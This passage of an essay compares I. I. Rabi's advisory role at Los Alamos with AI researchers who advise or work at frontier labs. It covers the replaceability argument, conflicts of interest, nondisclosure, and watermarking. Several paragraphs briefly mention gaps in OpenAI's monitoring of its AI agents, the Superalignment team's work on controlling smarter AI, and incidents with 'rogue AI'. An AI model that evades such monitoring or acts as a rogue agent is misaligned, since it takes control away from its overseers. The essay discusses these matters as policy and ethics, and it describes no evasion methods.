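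These claims are in dispute. In *Responsibility in scholarship* (2026), a reply to an article by Wilson on the two physicists, Barton Bernstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, asks what evidence there is that Garwin consulted for any outside defense contractor after 1952. He also points out that Garwin wrote to every US senator in July 1969 to oppose Safeguard, and openly stated that he had helped develop the concepts behind it. Bernstein's case is weaker on Bethe. He accepts that Bethe had financial ties to defense contractors, but denies that Wilson has shown they shaped Bethe's views. Wilson relied on Bethe's papers, which are now closed to researchers for national security reasons, so his claims about Bethe will be hard for others to check.

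Even if Wilson is wrong about Garwin's contracts, his argument shows that a job elsewhere makes an adviser free to object only if the adviser doesn't also depend on the project for money or standing. Rabi met this condition fairly well, since by his own account he stayed off the Los Alamos payroll. But he was a close friend of the director, which could have made some objections harder to raise.

The 1949 advice also fits part of Wilson's description. In the report opposing the super, the committee also called for more work on battlefield atomic weapons and was not satisfied with the current production of bomb material. Rabi and his colleagues objected to one weapon from inside a program they wanted to expand in other ways.

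### Influence on the laboratory and on the bomb

Advisers may also have influence that people give up by refusing to take part. Rabi certainly influenced how Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos, for example through the four conditions he drew up in January 1943, but that was before he became an adviser, while Oppenheimer still hoped to hire him. The conditions are better evidence for the bargaining power of people who haven't yet agreed to join than for the influence of advisers.

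There seems to be no record that Rabi tried, before Hiroshima, to influence how the government would use the bomb, though other scientists did. CERN Courier names Leo Szilard and James Franck as prominent among those who tried to warn policy makers about the consequences of nuclear weapons. According to *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* (Gronlund, 2023), Szilard and 68 others at the project's Chicago laboratory petitioned Truman on July 17, 1945, against using the bomb on Japan. At Los Alamos, Robert Wilson argued to Oppenheimer that the United States should demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited area.

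Rabi was well placed to do the same. He was at the Trinity test the day before Szilard's petition, and his friend Oppenheimer sat on the four-man scientific panel that advised the government on the bomb's use. But he later approved of the bombing and doubted that a demonstration would have worked, so he probably didn't want to change the decision. His silence therefore can't show whether an adviser could have changed it. All the scientists who tried failed, and most of them were on staff.

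Later cases are more encouraging, both for scientists who advise and for those who refuse to take part. Gronlund writes that a 1995 study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, strongly influenced President Clinton's decision to sign a treaty banning all nuclear tests. She also describes a boycott of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's program for shooting down missiles from space. The program's office wanted to fund university researchers partly because their names would help it win money from Congress. By May 1986, 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had pledged not to accept the program's funding. Clinton canceled the program in 1993.

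Lisbeth Gronlund helped report the results of that pledge, and the Cold War had ended by the time Clinton acted, so it is hard to know how much the boycott achieved. But it had the advantages over Meitner's refusal of being public and involving thousands of people. Rotblat also had more influence after he left Los Alamos than he had there. In the 1950s he calculated that the United States was greatly understating the radioactivity from its hydrogen bomb tests, and wide press coverage of his findings added to the public pressure against testing.

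Defenders of advising cannot easily argue both that Rabi had great influence over Los Alamos and that he contributed little to the bomb, because he used most of his influence to help the laboratory succeed. An adviser can consistently claim large influence and small responsibility only if the influence goes toward restraint.

### Williams's George

Someone who doubts that advising does any good might still do it, reasoning that refusing would achieve nothing because somebody else would do the work. The philosopher Bernard Williams examined this replaceability argument in his 1973 essay *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, using an invented chemist named George.

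George has poor health, small children and trouble finding a job. An older colleague can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the research will go on regardless, and that if George declines, the post will probably go to a man with no scruples who will pursue the research more zealously.

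A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, will tell George to take the job because his family will be better off and the weapons will arrive more slowly. George's distress counts against taking it, but is probably small compared with the harm the weapons could do.

Williams doubted that this was the right answer, and objected even more to calling it obvious. Consequentialism makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. It therefore requires George to treat his opposition to these weapons as one preference among others, and to abandon it whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would lead to a better outcome. Williams thought this demand was an attack on George's integrity, because that opposition is part of what his life is about.

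The consequentialist can answer that the weapons' victims have far more at stake than George does, and that refusing looks self-indulgent if it makes their deaths more likely. Williams expected this charge and thought it was circular, because George's refusal looks like mere squeamishness only to someone who already believes that results are all that matter.

Lepora and Goodin give another reason to doubt the replaceability argument. If four marksmen in a firing squad hit a prisoner at the same moment, no single shot makes the difference, because the other three would have killed the prisoner anyway. Yet Lepora and Goodin count each shot as a contribution, because it would have been decisive if the other guns had jammed. By the same reasoning, a willing replacement doesn't excuse someone who helps build a weapon. But that person may still have a reason to help if the replacement would do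 more harm.

George's reason for taking the job is that he would do good by being less zealous than his rival, which doesn't apply well to Rabi. Rabi wasn't slowing the bomb down. He was partly replaceable, since Oppenheimer could turn to Bohr and Fermi for advice, but nothing suggests that a replacement would have been more reckless. A present-day adviser could use this argument only by showing that they would restrain the project and that their likely replacement would not.

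Williams's objection affects advisers differently depending on what they are committed to. A person committed to never helping build such a weapon would break that commitment by consulting for even an afternoon. On that view, Meitner was right to refuse even though her refusal changed nothing. But a person who only wants to avoid spending years working on weapons can advise without breaking their commitment. Rabi's remark that he opposed his own participation rather than the project suggests that he saw his choice roughly this way.

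## How the example applies to AI researchers

Many writers have compared AI researchers with Manhattan Project scientists, but very few seem to mention Rabi. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, worked on AI safety at OpenAI for two years while on leave from the University of Texas, so his position was a little like Rabi's. Yet in Aaronson's review of the film *Oppenheimer*, *Long-awaited Shtetl-Optimized Barbenheimer post!*, Rabi appears only in a list of characters.

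### The physicists people choose as models

Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has worked on AI and spent time at Los Alamos in the 1990s, spoke before a private screening of *Oppenheimer* to an audience that included many AI workers. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (2023), he recalls asking a senior person at an AI startup, who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50%, why they worked there. They answered that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car." Nielsen often meets people who fear AI and work on it anyway, and he finds many of their justifications self-serving.

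Nielsen asked what moral choices such people have, and described five physicists who had faced a similar question. Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall gave the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union, which Nielsen thinks was a well-meant but terrible mistake. Robert Wilson joined the bomb project out of fear of Germany and regretted staying. Oppenheimer had the same fear, mixed with ambition. Rotblat left the project without expecting to change anything, but his decision eventually led to the Pugwash Conferences.

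All five took jobs at Los Alamos. Including Rabi would add someone who turned the job down, and who had the most bargaining power before he answered. It would also add a warning about self-deception, because an adviser who only visits a project can easily feel uninvolved in it, even while helping to recruit its leaders.

The mathematician Y Cooper recommends Meitner and Rotblat as models in *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, a Scientific American essay about the 2024 prizes. Cooper had discussed some worries about AI with Robbert Dijkgraaf, then director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, who suggested looking to Oppenheimer's life for guidance. After reading three biographies, Cooper was sure only of not wanting a life like Oppenheimer's. Cooper compares Rotblat with Ed Newton-Rex, who resigned from Stability AI because it trained models on copyrighted work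 without paying for it, and Meitner with Meredith Whittaker, who in 2018 voiced workers' objections to Google's part in Project Maven, a military program that used AI for drone targeting and surveillance.

Unlike Meitner, who would have nothing to do with the bomb, Rabi helped to build it after declining the post. His case suggests that people can learn little about a scientist's values from a refused job unless they also know what the scientist did next.

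Other comparisons also use famous physicists. William Saunders, who spent three years on safety teams at OpenAI, used to dream about what he would have done as a nuclear physicist in the 1940s. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, he hopes he would have resigned like Rotblat or signed Szilard's petition. Posner begins *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* with Szilard and Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt. In a 2023 article in Alta, Jennet Conant compares OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Oppenheimer, and warns that the government dispensed with Oppenheimer's advice soon after it had his invention. She is the granddaughter of James Conant, the official to whom Oppenheimer sent Rabi's four conditions.

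Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a profound responsibility. Rabi's case supports the claim about influence, but only influence over how a laboratory runs.

### Present-day advisers

In *OpenAI!*, a blog post from June 2022, Aaronson announced that he would take a year's leave, work mostly from home in Texas and sometimes visit OpenAI's office in San Francisco. He kept 30% of his time for his research center and students. He had signed a non-disclosure agreement, so he would share nothing proprietary, but he planned to blog his general thoughts about AI safety.

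Aaronson's year at OpenAI became two. He wrote in *Openness on OpenAI*, a May 2024 post, that he was a "temporary contractor" with no shares in the company. As far as he knew, he had not signed a non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticize a company. He doesn't mention his pay in either post.

These terms gave OpenAI most of Aaronson's working time. He called Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the two researchers who had recruited him, his "bosses," whereas Rabi answered to nobody at Los Alamos. Aaronson was therefore more like a visiting staff member than an outside consultant, although he had a secure job to go back to and no shares to lose.

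Aaronson's best-known project at OpenAI was a way to mark text written by ChatGPT. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the program picks one at random. His method replaces some of this randomness with the output of a pseudorandom function, a formula whose results look random to anyone without its secret key. The probabilities stay the same, so the writing gets no worse. Someone with the key can find the hidden pattern and say with more than 99.9% confidence that the text came from ChatGPT.

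OpenAI never used Aaronson's method for watermarking text. *Theory and AI Alignment* explains that the company worried, among other things, that customers would hate the idea and leave for a competitor. Google DeepMind deployed a similar method in its Gemini models. Rabi never had this problem during the war, because he and Oppenheimer both wanted the laboratory to succeed. An adviser whose recommendation could drive away a company's customers is in a much weaker position than Rabi was.

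Aaronson also saw how quickly an adviser can lose allies. He belonged to the Superalignment team, which Leike and Sutskever led and which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing unnamed sources, that the company never delivered the computing power it had promised the team. Both leaders resigned, and OpenAI split the team up. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company later did the same to a seven-person team it had created in 2024 to promote its mission of making AI benefit everyone. Rabi depended only on Oppenheimer, who stayed in charge until the war was over.

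Aaronson still thought well of OpenAI. He wrote that in two years he had never found a "smoke-filled room" where people laughed at anyone who took safety seriously. One reader, John Schilling, replied that if such a room existed, nobody would have let him in. That objection is fair for any adviser whose access depends on the company, but it isn't evidence that the room exists. Aaronson had admitted at the start that he couldn't prove OpenAI wasn't hiring him for his name.

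Outside evaluators have a narrower job. They test a company's systems or safeguards and report what is wrong with them. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reported gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents, and OpenAI said it had since widened the monitoring. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) describes a similar opportunity for evaluators at Anthropic. Evaluators who can publish have an advantage over Rabi's committee of 1949, whose advice against the hydrogen bomb was secret. They can also better answer the charge of complicity, since they look for faults rather than build the product. But a favorable report can make a dangerous product easier to sell.

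Formal advisory bodies inside companies can be weaker than they sound. Saunders describes how OpenAI drew up its preparedness framework, a set of rules for measuring dangerous abilities in its models. A Safety Advisory Group would advise on whether a model was safe enough to release, but the chief executive could overrule it. The first draft did not rule out releasing a model that OpenAI had put in the most dangerous category. Saunders and several colleagues, all ordinary employees, objected, and OpenAI committed not to release models in the top two categories unless it could reduce the risk. Their objection had a clearer effect than anything Aaronson reports.

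### Arguments about working at a frontier lab

One argument for joining an AI company is that some people can name a specific way their work would prevent a disaster. A speaker in *Debate*, an online exchange about whether it is ethical to work at AI companies, cites the people who made the atomic bomb's engineering safer. The speaker thinks that with a mechanism that concrete, even a 10% chance of averting the threat is reason enough to join. The example also shows a limit of the argument, since safer engineering made the bomb less likely to go off by accident but did not protect the people of Hiroshima.

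In *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, Joe Rogero argues for staying outside the AI labs. He credits them with important safety research, including a large share of the work on what happens inside AI models. But he thinks they put far more effort into making AI powerful, and that they will use their safety research to advance capabilities if they can. He doubts that one more researcher would improve the odds much.

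With stakes this high, one researcher can do a lot of good or harm by changing the odds slightly. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI development goes well, and that otherwise everyone dies. A researcher who raises the chance to 20.01% saves an average of 800,000 of the world's eight billion people, while one who lowers it to 19.99% causes as many additional deaths on average. High stakes alone are therefore no reason to join, and the decision depends on whether the particular job would do more for safety than for capabilities.

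People outside can also do things that employees find difficult. *Akash's Shortform* suggests evaluating the labs' plans, criticizing the labs when they break commitments, and talking to journalists and policymakers. It adds that many people who work on AI safety hope for a job at a lab, and rightly expect that a reputation as a critic would keep them from getting one. An outside adviser may have the same hope, or may want the company to ask for advice again. The best argument against staying outside is that outsiders know less. They may criticize a plan the company has already dropped, or miss a danger that only the staff can see.

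Some employees try to get the benefits of both by speaking publicly while they keep their jobs. In *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026), Huo interviewed researchers who think the companies are racing to build more capable systems while safety falls behind. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes one speaker who thinks Anthropic is making an honest effort but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligent AI. In Forlini's *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps* (2026), an OpenAI researcher proposes ways to prevent further incidents with rogue AI and complains of a wide gap between cybersecurity and AI safety experts.

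Statements like these give the public information that Los Alamos scientists had to keep secret, but the people who make them usually keep building the technology. A writer in U.S. Catholic complains that many AI scientists call for regulation while speeding up their own work. A company can also point to outspoken employees as proof of its honesty without changing its plans. Speaking out is more persuasive when it comes with a specific demand, as it did when Saunders and his colleagues objected to the preparedness framework.

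Researchers can also withhold their work. Cooper's example is Project Maven, which Google agreed to drop under pressure from its workers. The replaceability argument applies, because the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. But Google's employees stopped their own company from taking part, which an adviser could hardly have done alone.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Oppenheimer had feared the "solidarity of physicists" because he couldn't run a laboratory without them. OpenAI's employees had similar power, but they used it to bring Altman back rather than to demand safety conditions.

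### Differences between 1943 and now

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026), a commentator on nuclear policy, argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. Her examples include a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and an energy secretary who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." She examines who has the authority to launch weapons or release models, how nuclear safety compares with AI safety, and what follows from treating AI as a new Manhattan Project. These are questions about policy, not about whether a researcher should take a job. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* was also a response to calls for a crash program.

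The American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and Gibbons thinks the heads of frontier labs have a similarly dangerous amount of individual power when they decide to release a model. Oppenheimer had no such power, because the government decided how to use the bomb. Someone who advised a lab's chief executive today as closely as Rabi advised Oppenheimer might therefore influence both the research and the release.

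#### Enemies and rivals

The Allies were at war with a country they believed might build a bomb first. AI companies mostly compete with one another, although some people also describe a race with China. Saunders thinks people in a race should keep checking whether it is really close, and should write down in advance what would make them stop. Rotblat had a clear reason to stop once he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project. Commercial competition may never give an adviser such a clear reason, so one who doesn't set conditions at the start could easily go on for years.

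The war also gave Rabi a good alternative to Los Alamos, because he could work against the same enemy by developing radar. An AI researcher who turns down a lab needs a comparable alternative, such as safety research at a university or work for a regulator. Otherwise, turning down the job may keep the researcher out of harmful work without making anyone safer.

#### One laboratory or several

Oppenheimer ran the only laboratory of its kind in the country, so when physicists hesitated to join, he had to go to Washington on their behalf. AI researchers can choose between employers. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Google lost two prominent researchers in one month, Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. This competition should help such researchers win conditions from an employer. But a condition that slows one company down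 may help its rivals, which gives the company an excuse to refuse it.

#### Salary and shares

Money seems to have played little part in Rabi's decision, and he stayed off the Los Alamos payroll. Axios describes offers that AI researchers find hard to refuse, and researchers who want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies go public. Anthropic went public in November 2026. People who own shares in a company gain when it grows, which makes it harder for them to recommend that it slow down. A consultant can avoid this by working unpaid or for a fee too small to create the same problem.

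#### Confidentiality

Wartime secrecy was stricter than anything a company can impose. Rotblat could not tell even his colleagues why he was leaving, whereas David Robinson explained his views in The Atlantic when he quit OpenAI's safety team in 2026. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wants AI labs to run like nuclear power plants.

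Companies can also use contracts to keep people quiet. When Saunders left OpenAI, the company asked him and others to sign agreements under which they could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticized it. OpenAI dropped much of this arrangement after it became public. Aaronson had no shares to lose, which is one advantage of being a contractor. But consultants can face similar clauses, and Aram, a reader of Aaronson's blog, reported turning down a consulting agreement because of one.

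#### Safety advice and capabilities

Anyone who advised Los Alamos in 1943 was helping it to build a bomb. An AI adviser can try to help only with safety, but this moral advantage over Rabi may be smaller than it looks, because safety work overlaps with the work of making AI more useful. For example, safety researchers helped to develop the technique of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which made the chatbots both better behaved and much more useful as products.

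The size of this problem depends on the task. Aaronson's watermark would not have made ChatGPT more capable, and the company worried that it would make the product less attractive. Finding holes in a company's monitoring also seems unlikely to speed up capabilities research much, though it could make the company confident enough to run stronger systems. An adviser should be more suspicious of projects that a company would fund anyway for commercial reasons, and should give more weight to what a project does than to what the company calls it. The 2026 essay on Benjamin Wilson's book *Strange Stability* warns that words like "safety" and "alignment" can conceal as much as "stability" did in Cold War debates about nuclear weapons.

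#### Rabi's standing

Few AI researchers could get Rabi's terms. Holton (1999), in *I. I. Rabi As Educator and Science Warrior*, calls him "a superb physicist" and describes his Columbia laboratory as marvelously productive. Rabi was also a friend of Oppenheimer, the Los Alamos director, and had influence over other people Oppenheimer badly wanted.

A younger researcher who offers to advise a frontier lab has much less to bargain with than Rabi had. The lab may show them only what it chooses to, ignore their advice, and still mention the consultation in public. A few prominent scientists could probably insist on broad access and the right to publish, but they also get the most tempting job offers from these labs.
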